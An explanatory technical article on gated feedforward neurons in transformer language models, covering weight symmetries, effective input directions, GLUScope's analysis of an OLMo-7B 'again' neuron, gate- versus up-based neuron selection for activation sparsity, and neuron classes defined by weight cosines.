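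Negative values can also carry information about the input. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax*, studied a rare class of neurons whose removal makes a language model collapse. When such a neuron feeds a smooth activation function, it often maps two similar inputs to very different negative numbers, especially in early layers. These pairs involve syntactic tokens. ReLU would turn both numbers into zero, but SiLU keeps them distinct. For example, it turns −1.3 into −0.28 and −6 into −0.01.

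### Sign, length and order

If one multiplies a neuron's up-projection row by any nonzero number $c$ and divides its down-projection column by $c$, the factors cancel in what the neuron adds to the block's output:

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,(c\,u)\,\frac{w_{\text{down}}}{c}=\mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u\,w_{\text{down}}.$$

The case $c=-1$ is the sign flip that Gerstner and Schütze use to simplify their analysis. After the flip, the two-coordinate neuron has the up-projection row $(0,-1)$, and its activation on $(2,3)$ is −5.28. Its output column is also reversed, so the neuron's output is unchanged. A positive $c$ changes only the lengths of the row and column. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) lists this rescaling, which leaves the gate projection unchanged, among the exact symmetries of transformer models. Each neuron can have its own $c$.

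The gate row cannot be reversed or rescaled in the same way without changing the neuron's output. Reversing it changes $\mathrm{SiLU}(2)=1.76$ into $\mathrm{SiLU}(-2)=-0.24$, and no change to the other two vectors can compensate on all inputs. Doubling it changes 1.76 into 3.93, which is more than double. The sign and length of a gate row are therefore real properties of the neuron.

The same is true of the input row of a GPT-2 neuron, since its dot product goes through GELU. So the sign and length of a GPT-2 "up-projection" row matter, unlike those of a Llama up-projection row. Kimi K3 is an intermediate case. Its cap on the up value, $25\tanh(u/25)$, changes sign when $u$ does, so the flip still works exactly, but rescaling the row changes how soon the cap takes effect.

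A statement such as "this up-projection row points toward the word *again*" is therefore incomplete until one adds which way the down-projection column points. Some combinations of the weights don't have this problem:

- The cosine between the up-projection row and the down-projection column is independent of $c$, including its sign.
- The product of their lengths is fixed, though neither length is.
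- The cosine between the gate row and either of the other two vectors keeps its size but changes sign under a flip.

Gerstner and Schütze build their six input-output classes, which a later section covers, from quantities of this kind.

Neurons also have no natural order. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (Lau and Su, 2026) describes how the block's function stays the same when its gate rows, up-projection rows and down-projection columns are reordered together. The number 10,972 in a neuron's name is only its storage position, so there is no reason to expect that neuron to be related to neuron 10,972 in a separately trained model.

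Reordering only one of the three sets of vectors does change the function. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) point out in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* that shuffling the output columns alone preserves every statistic computed from a single set, such as the distribution of vector lengths. Analyzing the up-projection matrix by itself therefore cannot reveal which output goes with which input.

### How rescaling affects gradients

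Two versions of a neuron that differ only in $c$ compute the same output but train differently. If the up-projection row is $c$ times longer and the down-projection column is $c$ times shorter, the gradient of the loss is $c$ times smaller for the row and $c$ times larger for the column. Under plain gradient descent, the row therefore moves $c^2$ times less relative to its length, and the column moves $c^2$ times more. Adam, the optimizer family that most language models use, largely removes the difference in gradient size, so both versions get about the same numerical update. Relative to their lengths, the longer row still changes less and the shorter column changes more.

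Kim proves that gradient descent, AdamW, Lion and other standard optimizers can't keep two such models equivalent when both use the same learning rate. In one experiment, Kim rescaled pairs of matrices in a partly trained model with 124 million parameters, then resumed training. The loss was almost unchanged at the restart, but final perplexity was 3.78 higher than in an unmodified run. Periodically making the two matrices in each pair equal in overall size reduced that gap to within 0.02. Kim's exact pairs also include attention matrices, so the effect isn't specific to the up-projection.

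Rescaling also undermines a simple way of ranking neurons by importance. Let $G_{\text{up}}$ and $G_{\text{down}}$ be the lengths of the gradients for a neuron's up-projection row and down-projection column. After rescaling, their combined size is

$$S(c)=\sqrt{\frac{G_{\text{up}}^2}{c^2}+c^2\,G_{\text{down}}^2}.$$

This has no upper limit as $c$ grows. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, proves that one can produce any ranking of the neurons by choosing their scales, without changing the model's predictions, as long as neither gradient is zero. Raw gradient sizes for these weights are therefore a poor measure of what a neuron contributes.

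Rescaling does not change the product of a weight and its gradient, because the factors of $c$ cancel. It also does not change the gradient of the loss with respect to the block's *input*. For the gradient of a single neuron's activation with respect to the input, rescaling changes the length and possibly the sign, but not the line the gradient lies on. This gradient can be used to combine the gate row and the up-projection row into one direction.

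### The effective input direction

The gradient of the activation gives the direction in which a small change to the input raises $a$ fastest. By the product rule, it is

$$\nabla_x a=\mathrm{SiLU}'(g)\,u\,w_{\text{gate}}+\mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,w_{\text{up}}.$$

For a large positive gate value, the slope $\mathrm{SiLU}'(g)$ is close to 1 and $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)$ is close to $g$. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore use the approximation

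$$\nabla_x a\approx u\,w_{\text{gate}}+g\,w_{\text{up}}.$$

Each row is multiplied by the other row's value. If the gate value is large and the up value is small, raising the up value increases the activation fastest.

When $g$ and $u$ are also about equal, the gradient points roughly along $w_{\text{up}}+w_{\text{gate}}$. When $u$ is negative and about as large as $g$ in magnitude, the gradient points roughly along $w_{\text{up}}-w_{\text{gate}}$. The activation is then negative, so moving the input in the opposite direction, $w_{\text{gate}}-w_{\text{up}}$, strengthens it. Shabalin and Piotrowski call these combinations the neuron's effective encoders and treat each neuron as two features, one for each sign of its activation. Here, "effective input direction" means the same as "effective encoder".

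The two-coordinate neuron shows how much the conditions matter, because its rows sum to $(1,1)$, at 45 degrees to the gate row.

| Input $(g,u)$ | Exact gradient | Approximation | Angle of the exact gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(6,6)$ | $(6.07,\,5.99)$ | $(6,\,6)$ | 45° |
| $(2,3)$ | $(3.27,\,1.76)$ | $(3,\,2)$ | 28° |
| $(10,1)$ | $(1.00,\,10.00)$ | $(1,\,10)$ | 84° |
| $(-1,3)$ | $(0.22,\,-0.27)$ | $(3,\,-1)$ | −51° |

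The sum of the rows is accurate for $(6,6)$ and tolerable for $(2,3)$. The gradient approximation still works for $(10,1)$, but the sum is a poor substitute because the two values differ so much. Both approximations fail for $(-1,3)$.

The last case also reverses the neuron's response to its up-projection row, so raising $u$ lowers the activation. Oh and colleagues use an average gradient of this kind to describe what a neuron responds to. They note that in a gated block this gradient includes the gate value, which can be negative on average if the gate is usually closed. An analysis based on the weights alone can then give the opposite sign from one based on the neuron's behavior.

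The simple sum also has the weakness that it depends on the arbitrary scale $c$. If we multiply the up-projection row of the two-coordinate neuron by 10 and divide its down-projection column by 10, the neuron computes the same output, but the sum of its input rows becomes $(1,10)$, which is at 84 degrees to the gate row instead of 45. The direction of the gradient approximation doesn't change. On the input $(2,3)$, the new up value is 30, so the approximation gives $30\,(1,0)+2\,(0,10)=(30,20)$, which points the same way as the original $(3,2)$.

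Scale also affects the relation between a neuron's two effective input directions. Shabalin and Piotrowski describe them as approximately orthogonal because the gate and up-projection rows are. But the dot product is

$$(w_{\text{up}}+w_{\text{gate}})\cdot(w_{\text{up}}-w_{\text{gate}})=\|w_{\text{up}}\|^2-\|w_{\text{gate}}\|^2,$$

so the two directions are orthogonal exactly when the rows have equal *length*, whatever the angle between them. In the rescaled example, the directions $(1,10)$ and $(-1,10)$ have a cosine of 0.98, though the rows themselves are still orthogonal.

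The simple sum seems to work reasonably well at the scales that training produces. Shabalin and Piotrowski sampled 300 neurons from three layers of Gemma 3 4B and found that the average gradient direction at strong activations roughly matched the prediction. Dividing each row by its length before adding or subtracting is safer in general. The result no longer depends on $c$, apart from the sign. It is also the direction that maximizes the product $gu$ for an input of fixed length, because it is an eigenvector of the neuron's quadratic form, as a later section explains.

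### Double checking

Even an accurate effective input direction does not fully describe a gated neuron. For the two-coordinate neuron, the inputs $(5,0)$ and $(2.5,2.5)$ have the same dot product with $(1,1)$, so a ReLU neuron with $(1,1)$ as its input row would respond equally to both. The gated neuron outputs 0 for the first and 5.78 for the second, because a large output requires the input to match both of its rows.

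Gerstner and Schütze argue that neurons use this property to detect a single concept more precisely, which they call double checking. Suppose a concept corresponds to the direction $(1,1)$. The rows $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are orthogonal, yet each has a cosine of about 0.71 with the concept. An input that contains the concept raises both values, while an input that matches one row for an unrelated reason will usually leave the other value low.

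The share of inputs that can activate the neuron strongly in the positive direction shows the benefit. If both rows are $(1,0)$, every input with a positive first coordinate can do this, which is half the plane. If the rows are orthogonal, say $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, both coordinates must be positive, which leaves a quarter. In general, if inputs are equally likely to point in any direction and the rows are $\theta$ degrees apart, the share is $(180-\theta)/360$.

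The clearest of Gerstner and Schütze's examples is neuron 29.4180 of OLMo-7B, which promotes the word "there". Its gate and up-projection rows have a cosine similarity of only −0.03. Both respond when the model predicts a word for a place, such as "here" or "therein", but to different aspects of that prediction. The neuron's strongest positive activation comes after "here or". In neuron 28.9766, which promotes "well", the two rows are more similar, with a cosine of 0.48. Its strongest activation comes on "Oh" in a text that continues with ", well".

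Gerstner and Schütze found that the gate and up-projection rows are close to orthogonal for most neurons in the 12 models they studied, and they suggest that the usefulness of double checking may explain this. The orthogonality is weak evidence of double checking, because two unrelated rows would look orthogonal too. Random vectors with 4,096 coordinates, the width of OLMo-7B, typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value. A neuron with orthogonal rows may check one concept twice, or it may check two different concepts, as neuron 30.10972 seems to do with "when" and time-related words. Telling these cases apart requires looking at what each row matches and which texts activate the neuron.

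### Neuron 31.9634 and the word "again"

Looking only at the strongest activations can be misleading, because the sign combinations may have different meanings. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) introduced a tool that shows each combination separately. They ran OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens from Dolma, its training data, and counted how often each combination occurred in each neuron. For every combination, they also saved the 16 texts with the most extreme values of $g$, $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)$, $u$ and $a$. The data set covers every neuron in the model, and the GLUScope website displays a selection.

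The main example is neuron 31.9634, in the model's last layer. All three of its weight vectors lie nearly along the direction for "again", some pointing the same way and others the opposite way. The 2025 and 2026 papers describe the neuron differently.

| | 2025 paper | GLUScope |
|---|---|---|
| Gate row | away from "again" | away from "again" |
| Up-projection row | toward "again" | away from "again" |
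| Down-projection column | away from "again" | toward "again" |
| Strongest activation before "meanwhile" and similar words | 5.12 | −5.12 |
| Strongest activation of the opposite sign, on "door" | −3.48 | 3.48 |

The two descriptions differ only by the flip symmetry, so they don't contradict each other. GLUScope reverses the up-projection row and the down-projection column, which changes the sign of every activation but leaves every output the same. The gate row can't be flipped, and it has the same direction in both papers. The cosine between the gate and up-projection rows is −0.72 in the 2025 paper and 0.72 in GLUScope's version. The cosine between the up-projection row and the down-projection column is −0.85 in both.

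In GLUScope's version, the gate and up values usually have opposite signs, even though both input rows point away from "again".

| Gate value | Up value | Share of tokens | Strongest activation | Effect on "again" | Typical contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | negative | 67.7% | −5.12 | lowers it | before "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" |
| positive | positive | about 15%, with the row below | 3.48 | raises it | no clear pattern |
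| negative | positive | (in the row above) | not given | lowers it | no clear pattern |
| negative | negative | 17.3% | 1.58 | raises it | "again" is a plausible next word |

If the inputs were spread symmetrically around zero, every input would have an equally likely opposite, and no combination of signs could occur more than half the time. A share of 67.7 percent therefore means that the inputs have a consistent bias, which has a positive dot product with the gate row and a negative one with the up-projection row. The angle between two rows is not enough to predict which signs will occur in real text.

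In the most common case, the neuron makes "again" less likely before words such as "meanwhile". Gerstner and Schütze suggest that this keeps the related word "again" from competing with the correct one. They hypothesize that the neuron activates on "door" to correct for a side effect of the model representing more concepts than it has dimensions, which is that the residual stream sometimes points away from "again" for unrelated reasons.

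The neuron is easiest to interpret when its gate is *closed*. After the word "once", for example, "again" is already a likely continuation. Both input rows point away from "again", so the gate and up values are both negative. SiLU turns the slightly negative gate value into a small negative number. Multiplying that by the negative up value gives a positive activation, so the neuron adds some "again" to the residual stream. With a ReLU gate, it would add nothing in these contexts. The largest activation of this kind is 1.58, which requires an up value of at least 5.7 in magnitude because SiLU never goes below −0.28. A large up value can therefore produce a noticeable output even when the gate is nominally closed.

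A tool that lists only the strongest positive and negative activations, such as the older Neuroscope website, would show the cases that reach 3.48 and −5.12 but miss those related to "again". Gerstner and Schütze present the neuron as the first demonstration that negative values of SiLU can play a crucial role in a transformer. The evidence is suggestive for this one neuron, but they chose it because they expected it to be interpretable. They also identified its role from weights and example texts, without testing how removing the negative values affects the model's predictions.

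In the GLUScope data set, Gerstner and Schütze also found a strong negative correlation between how often a neuron's gate value is positive and the cosine between its up-projection row and down-projection column. Neurons that strengthen what they read when open therefore tend to be closed more often than others, which suggests that closed gates matter more widely. This fits the finding in *Closed Gates Leak* that such neurons do most of their layer's damping while closed.

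## Whether the gate or the up-projection decides which neurons matter

If a neuron's gate decides whether the neuron takes part in the computation, the gate value alone should predict which hidden activations are large. Research on speeding up inference by skipping neurons that contribute little tests this prediction. In ordinary trained models, the gate value works well enough for choosing a quarter of the neurons to skip, but the up value is clearly better for choosing three quarters. Further training with most neurons skipped removes or reverses this difference.

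### Choosing neurons from one branch

When a model writes text for a single user, loading the weights from memory takes more time than the arithmetic. Skipping a neuron saves loading most of its weights, but one has to choose the neuron before computing its activation. Yin and Li (2026), in *SGA-Sparse*, define two ways to do this in a block with $m$ neurons:

- **Gate-based selection** computes all $m$ gate values and keeps the $k$ neurons with the largest $|\mathrm{SiLU}(g)|$. It then computes up values and outputs for those neurons only.
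- **Up-based selection** computes all $m$ up values and keeps the $k$ neurons with the largest $|u|$. It then computes gate values and outputs for those neurons only.

The remaining neurons keep their exact activations, so any loss of quality comes from skipping the others. The method always uses one of the three matrices in full, so skipping 75 percent of the neurons saves only 50 percent of the block's computation.

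Another method is to keep the neurons with the largest final activation magnitude, $|a|$. Computing $a$ for every neuron requires the full gate and up-projection matrices, so this method can save work only in the down-projection. It is mainly used as a reference for the other two methods.

### Exact zeros and small values

Activation sparsity means that most hidden activations tend to be zero or close to zero on any given input, with different neurons active on different inputs. ReLU produces exact zeros, so skipping those neurons doesn't change the block's output. *Deja Vu* (2023) applied this to the older two-matrix block. For each input, a small trained predictor selected a small set of neurons in advance, and the block computed only their rows in the first matrix and the matching columns in the second.

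SiLU is zero only when its input is exactly zero, so nearly every SwiGLU neuron contributes something, and skipping any of them is an approximation. Some researchers replace SiLU with ReLU and train the model further, which they call ReLUfication. *CATS* (2024) instead kept SiLU and introduced a way to select neurons by applying a threshold to the gate's output. It treated each neuron as a tiny expert in a mixture of experts. If SiLU output only 0 or 1, it would switch the rest of the neuron's computation off or on.

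In the same year, Guo and colleagues also used the finished activation, but to delete weights permanently. They scored each gate and up-projection weight by multiplying its size by the square root of its neuron's typical activation size. Deleting two of every four weights in Llama 2 7B's feedforward blocks raised perplexity from 5.47 to 8.48 with their method and to 9.55 with Wanda, an earlier method that scores those weights by the size of the block's inputs. In Gemma 7B, perplexity rose from 7.00 to 13.69 with their method and to 32.50 with Wanda. The methods also differ in which weights they compare with each other, so the activation score may not explain all of the improvement.

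### Gate-based and up-based selection without further training

Yin and Li compared the two selection methods in three Llama models without changing any weights. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B, with accuracy averaged over eight multiple-choice tasks.

| Neurons skipped | Accuracy, gate-based | Accuracy, up-based | Perplexity, gate-based | Perplexity, up-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
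| none | 67.7 | 67.7 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 25% | 67.6 | 67.8 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 50% | 64.5 | 65.5 | 7.8 | 7.2 |
| 75% | 51.0 | 57.8 | 28.4 | 13.4 |
| 85% | 42.0 | 50.3 | 956.8 | 27.9 |

The smaller models show the same pattern. In Llama 3.2 3B with 75 percent of neurons skipped, gate-based selection scored 43.0 and up-based selection scored 55.9. At 85 percent the gap narrowed to 9.8 points, mainly because gate-based selection had fallen to 37.5, close to the score of about 35 that guessing would give.

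*COUNTDOWN* (Cheon and Kang, 2025) had already proposed selecting neurons by their up values. *Prox* compares this method with *CATS* in ten models from the Qwen, Mistral, Llama and Gemma families, skipping 60, 75 or 90 percent of the neurons. (The stated sparsity levels are 40, 50 and 60 percent because they refer to the work saved across all three matrices.) Up-based selection had the higher average task score in all 30 comparisons. Gate-based selection had better perplexity in four of them, three at the lowest sparsity level.

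The result also holds inside a mixture of experts. *FloE* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) set small values to zero in Mixtral 8×7B. Choosing by the finished activation did the least damage, raising perplexity by only about 0.5 at 50 percent sparsity, and choosing by the gate's output did the most. Choosing by the up value did about as much damage at 80 percent sparsity as choosing by the finished activation did at 90 percent.

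*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) measured critical sparsity, the highest sparsity at which a model keeps at least 99 percent of its original accuracy. In Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, the gate and up branches tolerated similar amounts of sparsity, while the finished activations generally tolerated the most. Yin and Li cite the study as evidence that the gate is the worse guide. The similarity between the branches is still compatible with their results, because critical sparsity allows only a 1 percent loss of accuracy, and the two branches differ most when the damage is heavier.

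### Why the up value predicts size better

In two layers of Mixtral, Zhou and colleagues found that the gate values form roughly a bell curve centered below zero. SiLU's outputs then cluster near −0.28, the function's minimum. SiLU is nearly flat there, so it maps a wide range of gate values to almost the same output. Among these neurons, differences in activation size come mostly from the up value.

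Suppose one neuron has $g=0.5$ and $u=0.2$, and another has $g=-1.3$ and $u=4$. Their activations are

$$0.31\times0.2\approx0.06\qquad\text{and}\qquad-0.28\times4\approx-1.11.$$

Gate-based selection ranks the first neuron higher, although the second has an activation 18 times as large. Up-based selection ranks this pair correctly but makes other mistakes. For example, it may skip a neuron with $g=6$ and $u=0.3$ because the up value is small, even though the activation is 1.8.

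Zhou and colleagues prove that up-based selection causes a smaller expected error in the block's output than gate-based selection if the up values are normally distributed around zero, the gate outputs follow an exponential distribution starting at −0.28, the two are independent, and the down-projection weights are random. With the exponential distribution they fitted to Mixtral, their formulas imply that skipping 70 percent of the neurons loses 22 percent of the sum of squared activations under up-based selection and 52 percent under gate-based selection.

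The second figure probably overstates the gate's disadvantage. The fitted curve allows for almost no large positive gate outputs, but Shabalin and Piotrowski found that strongly active neurons mostly have positive gate values. The independence assumption is also doubtful for neurons whose gate and up-projection rows point in similar directions.

### Selecting by an approximate product

Knowing the finished activations in advance would make skipping neurons much less harmful to the model's predictions. *Prox* tests this ideal case by computing every activation and keeping only the largest. Skipping 70 percent of the neurons this way raised perplexity by less than 3 percent in most of the models tested.

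The likely reason is that a few neurons account for most of the total activity. Shabalin and Piotrowski describe a single neuron's activations as sharply peaked at zero, with heavy tails on both sides. *Prox* reports a similar shape across a layer's neurons, close to a Laplace distribution. In an exact Laplace distribution, the largest 30 percent of values by magnitude account for 88 percent of the sum of squares, compared with 78 percent in a normal distribution.

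To use the product without paying for it in full, *Prox* works in two stages:

1. It drops the smallest coordinates of the input and multiplies the rest by 4-bit copies of the gate and up-projection matrices. This gives a rough value of $a$ for every neuron.
2. It keeps the neurons whose rough values exceed a threshold, and recomputes their activations with the original weights.

The first stage only has to rank the neurons roughly. In one layer of Qwen3-8B, selection from the reduced input agreed with exact selection on 82 percent of the chosen neurons. Using the rough values as the final activations worked much worse, lowering Qwen3-8B's task score from 68.6 to 44.3 at the highest sparsity level.

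The results can also show how much the gate value contributes beyond the up value. The table gives task scores averaged over the ten models. "Work saved" accounts for the computation used in the first stage.

| Selection by | Neurons skipped | Work saved | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no selection) | 0% | 0% | 71.6 |
| Gate value | 75% | 50% | 46.4 |
| Up value | 75% | 50% | 64.8 |
| Product, using 90% of input coordinates | 70% | 50% | 69.9 |
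| Product, using 30% of input coordinates | 77% | 70% | 65.2 |

For the same amount of work, the product is about 5 points better than the up value and 23 points better than the gate value. The gate therefore adds useful information, but the up value already contains most of what is needed to rank the neurons. An exact up value is about as good a guide as a rough product (third and last rows), but the rough product saves more work.

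### Size and meaning

A branch that predicts the size of a neuron's activation does not necessarily determine what the neuron represents. Selection compares different neurons on the same token, whereas interpreting a neuron means comparing its responses to different tokens. A neuron whose up-projection row has an unusually large norm tends to have a large up value on most tokens, so up-based selection will often keep it whatever the text is about. None of these experiments separates such constant differences between neurons from differences that depend on the text.

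The length of an up-projection row is also arbitrary, as the previous section explained, but $|u|$ and $|a|$ both grow with it. Rescaling neurons could therefore ruin up-based selection without changing the full model's output, while gate-based selection would be unaffected. The advantage of the up value thus depends on the scales that training produces.

*WINA* describes a score that avoids this problem when applied to the down-projection. It multiplies the size of each activation by the length of the corresponding weight column. In a gated block this gives $|a|\,\|w_{\text{down}}\|$, the length of the vector that the neuron adds to the block's output, and rescaling doesn't change it.

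Selection by size also ignores the sign of the up value, and it favors strong activations over interpretable ones. The "again" neuron in OLMo-7B, for example, is easiest to interpret when its gate is closed and its activation is fairly small.

Even the importance of the up-projection matrix as a whole depends on how one damages it. Zhou and colleagues stored one of Mixtral's three feedforward matrices at a time with very few bits per weight, and the up-projection was the least sensitive. Storing it at one bit gave less than half the perplexity that storing the gate projection at one bit did. For Qwen3-8B, however, *Prox* reports that the automatic search in TEAL, a method that drops small inputs to each matrix, generally dropped the fewest inputs to the up-projection. This suggests that the up-projection was the most sensitive of the three.

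### How further training changes the result

The sparsity in the experiments above is natural, meaning that ordinary training produced it without being set up to do so. Yin and Li also studied sparsity they imposed. They applied gate-based selection in every feedforward block and continued training all the weights on next-token prediction. Neurons skipped on one token received no gradient from that token but could still be selected on later ones. They trained a second set of models with up-based selection for comparison.

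In Llama 3.2 3B with 75 percent of neurons skipped, gate-based selection started 12.9 points behind up-based selection and caught up during training. With 85 percent skipped, it overtook up-based selection after about 2.5 billion tokens and led by 1.5 points after 10 billion, averaged over four random seeds. The table gives the accuracy after longer runs of about 30 billion tokens, or 10 billion for Qwen, with figures for the original models in parentheses.

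| Model | 75% skipped, gate | 75% skipped, up | 85% skipped, gate | 85% skipped, up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B (54.9) | 54.7 | 54.6 | 54.1 | 54.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (62.6) | 61.5 | 60.5 | 61.2 | 59.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (67.7) | 66.0 | 64.6 | 65.0 | 63.9 |
| Qwen3.5 4B (66.6) | 65.6 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 63.4 |

In the smallest model, the two methods are nearly equal in accuracy. In the others, gate-based selection leads by 0.9 to 1.4 points. The comparison with the original models is less informative, because those didn't receive the extra training. Llama 3.2 1B with 75 percent of its neurons skipped scored 67.4 on the ARC-Easy science questions, up from 60.4 for the original, so the extra training evidently helped on some tasks. But its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 9.7 to 12.4.

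Yin and Li suggest that SiLU's shape makes the gate easy to adapt into a switch. When neurons are selected by their up values, the same number both ranks a neuron and sets the value that passes through, and these two uses can conflict. For example, a neuron can't easily have a small up value and still be selected. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. Exact zeros don't seem to be necessary. With 85 percent of neurons skipped and 20 billion tokens of training, the 3B model scored 60.8 with its original SiLU gate and 59.8 after ReLUfication.

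The gate can therefore learn to select neurons, even though it does so poorly in the original models. But the additional training also changes how the model uses its neurons. Yin and Li found that each retrained model worked best near the sparsity level it was trained at, and that accuracy fell even when they skipped fewer neurons. So their retrained models are weak evidence about what the gate does in an ordinary Llama or Qwen model.

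## How up-projection weights align with output weights across layers

In gated models, many neurons write roughly along the direction that their up-projection row reads. In the early-middle layers, the output and up-projection vectors mostly point the same way, so a neuron whose gate is open strengthens the component it reads. In the last layers, they more often point opposite ways, which weakens that component. Gerstner and Schütze found this pattern in 2025 by computing cosines between weight vectors. They proposed that early-middle layers add related concepts to the residual stream and that late layers remove unwanted ones.

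Later work on gated models supports the pattern in the weights of early-middle layers. The proposal about concepts is less certain, mainly because most gates are closed on any given token, and a closed gate reverses a neuron's effect.

### Three cosines and one meaningful sign

A neuron's gate row, up-projection row and down-projection column all have the same dimension as the residual stream, so any two of them can be compared by cosine similarity. Computing all three cosines for every neuron takes less than a minute per model on one GPU.

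Only the up-down cosine's sign is meaningful on its own. Reversing a neuron's up-projection row and down-projection column together changes the sign of both cosines that involve the gate row. In OLMo-7B's neuron 30.10972, the "when" neuron, the gate-up cosine is −0.45, the gate-down cosine is 0.58 and the up-down cosine is −0.42. After the reversal, they are 0.45, −0.58 and −0.42. The two gate cosines have opposite signs in both versions, so their signs are meaningful only together.

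The up-down sign also has a direct meaning for what the neuron does. The neuron adds $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u\,w_{\text{down}}$ to the residual stream. Leaving normalization aside, this changes the reading along the up-projection row by

$$w_{\text{up}}\cdot\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u\,w_{\text{down}}\big)=\mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,(w_{\text{up}}\cdot w_{\text{down}})\,u.$$

If the gate is open and the up-down cosine is positive, the change has the same sign as $u$, so it increases the reading's magnitude. If the cosine is negative, the change opposes $u$. The corresponding change along the gate row is $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot w_{\text{down}})\,u$, which can raise or lower the gate reading depending on the sign of $u$.

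If the two-coordinate neuron from before, with gate row $(1,0)$ and up-projection row $(0,1)$, has the down-projection column $(0.6,0.8)$, it adds about $(3.2,4.2)$ to the input $(2,3)$ and subtracts the same amount from $(2,-3)$. The results are about $(5.2,7.2)$ and $(-1.2,-7.2)$. The second coordinate moves further from zero in both cases, while the first, which the gate row reads, rises for the first input and falls for the second.

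### Six classes of neuron

Gerstner and Schütze sort neurons by whether the absolute values of their up-down and gate-down cosines exceed 0.5. The table gives only the absolute value of the gate-down cosine because its sign is arbitrary. The examples come from the last four layers of OLMo-7B.

| Class | Up-down cosine | Gate-down cosine, size | Example neuron and its main word | Its up-down and gate-down cosines |
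|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | 28.4737, "review" | 0.71, 0.505 |
| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | 28.9766, "well" | 0.60, 0.41 |
| Depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 | 31.9634, "again" | −0.85, 0.72 |
| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | below 0.5 | 29.10900, "these" | −0.58, 0.499 |
| Proportional change | between −0.5 and 0.5 | above 0.5 | 30.10972, "when" | −0.42, 0.58 |
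| Orthogonal output | between −0.5 and 0.5 | below 0.5 | 29.4180, "there" | 0.07, 0.41 |

"Conditional" means that the gate row points in a different direction from the one the neuron changes, so the gate can supply a separate condition for the change. A proportional change neuron writes along its gate row, and the amount and sign of the change depend on the up value. An orthogonal output neuron writes in a direction that neither input row matches closely.

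The simplest case is enrichment neuron 28.4737, which promotes "review" when the residual stream already contains "review". It activates most strongly on the line break after an e-book's description, where the text continues with "Reviews".

Depletion is less intuitive, because a neuron can promote a word by reducing a component of the stream that points away from it. The up-projection row of neuron 29.10900 points away from "these", and its down-projection column points toward it. When the stream points away from "these" and contains words such as "today" or "nowadays", the neuron adds "these", which cancels part of what its up-projection row read. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that "these" is plausible there because of the phrase "these days".

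The cosine between a neuron's gate and up-projection rows doesn't affect its class but can make it atypical. In a typical enrichment neuron, both rows and the output column lie near one line. The two-coordinate neuron above counts as enrichment because its rows have cosines of 0.8 and 0.6 with its output column, but it is atypical because the rows are orthogonal. A conditional neuron is atypical if its gate row is close to its up-projection row.

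### The survey of twelve models

Gerstner and Schütze applied the method to 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, OLMo, Qwen and Yi families. In Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, 25 percent of neurons fall outside the orthogonal output class, meaning they write along a direction they read. In layers 7 to 11, the share reaches 50 percent. More than 80 percent of these neurons are conditional enrichment neurons.

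OLMo-7B has a larger share of aligned neurons, about 45 percent. The table counts all 352,256 of its neurons.

| Class in OLMo-7B | Neurons | Share | Atypical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal output | 192,377 | 54.6% | – |
| Conditional enrichment | 122,347 | 34.7% | 674 |
| Proportional change | 23,942 | 6.8% | 128 |
| Conditional depletion | 12,483 | 3.5% | 44 |
| Depletion | 847 | 0.2% | 604 |
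| Enrichment | 260 | 0.1% | 236 |

Only 24 neurons in the model show plain enrichment, in which all three vectors lie near one line. Most neurons have nearly orthogonal gate and up-projection rows, so a down-projection column that aligns strongly with one row usually can't align strongly with the other. If the rows are exactly orthogonal, the squares of the up-down and gate-down cosines sum to at most 1.

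In every model, conditional enrichment dominates the early-middle layers. The median up-down cosine peaks there and later falls below zero, so when their gates are open, most neurons in the later layers weaken what they read. The last few layers, 25 to 27 in Llama-3.2-3B, also contain a separate cluster of neurons close to depletion.

The first layer varies widely between models. In Yi, 68 percent of first-layer neurons are conditional enrichment neurons. These neurons are then almost absent until layers 11 to 17 of 32, where they make up about 25 percent of each layer. The OLMo models also have many conditional depletion neurons in the layers after those with many enrichment neurons. This is clearest in OLMo-1B, where 1,418 of the 8,192 neurons in layer 9 of 16 are conditional depletion neurons.

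The 0.5 threshold easily rules out chance, since it is about 30 times the typical cosine between two random vectors of OLMo-7B's width. It may be too permissive for stronger conclusions, because a down-projection column with a cosine of 0.5 has only a quarter of its squared length along the up-projection row. The cosine does not determine the direction of the rest.

The boundaries between classes are also somewhat arbitrary, as Gerstner and Schütze acknowledge. Two of their examples lie almost exactly on a boundary: neuron 29.10900 counts as conditional because its gate-down cosine has an absolute value of 0.499, and neuron 28.4737 counts as unconditional because its cosine is 0.505. Many orthogonal output neurons belong to groups that lie clearly above or below zero rather than around it, so they too strengthen or weaken their input to some extent. The class counts therefore describe a continuous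 spread of cosines, and the shift of the median across layers is the more reliable result.

### Ungated models have a different pattern

In GPT-2, an older model with two-matrix blocks, neurons with opposed input and output weights lie mostly in the earlier layers, according to Gerstner and Schütze's account of work by Gurnee and colleagues. OPT, a family of ReLU models from Meta, also uses two-matrix blocks, and Voita and colleagues found neurons in its early layers that detect particular tokens and then suppress them. They identified these neurons by their behavior, not their weights, so the neurons may not be depletion neurons in the sense used here.

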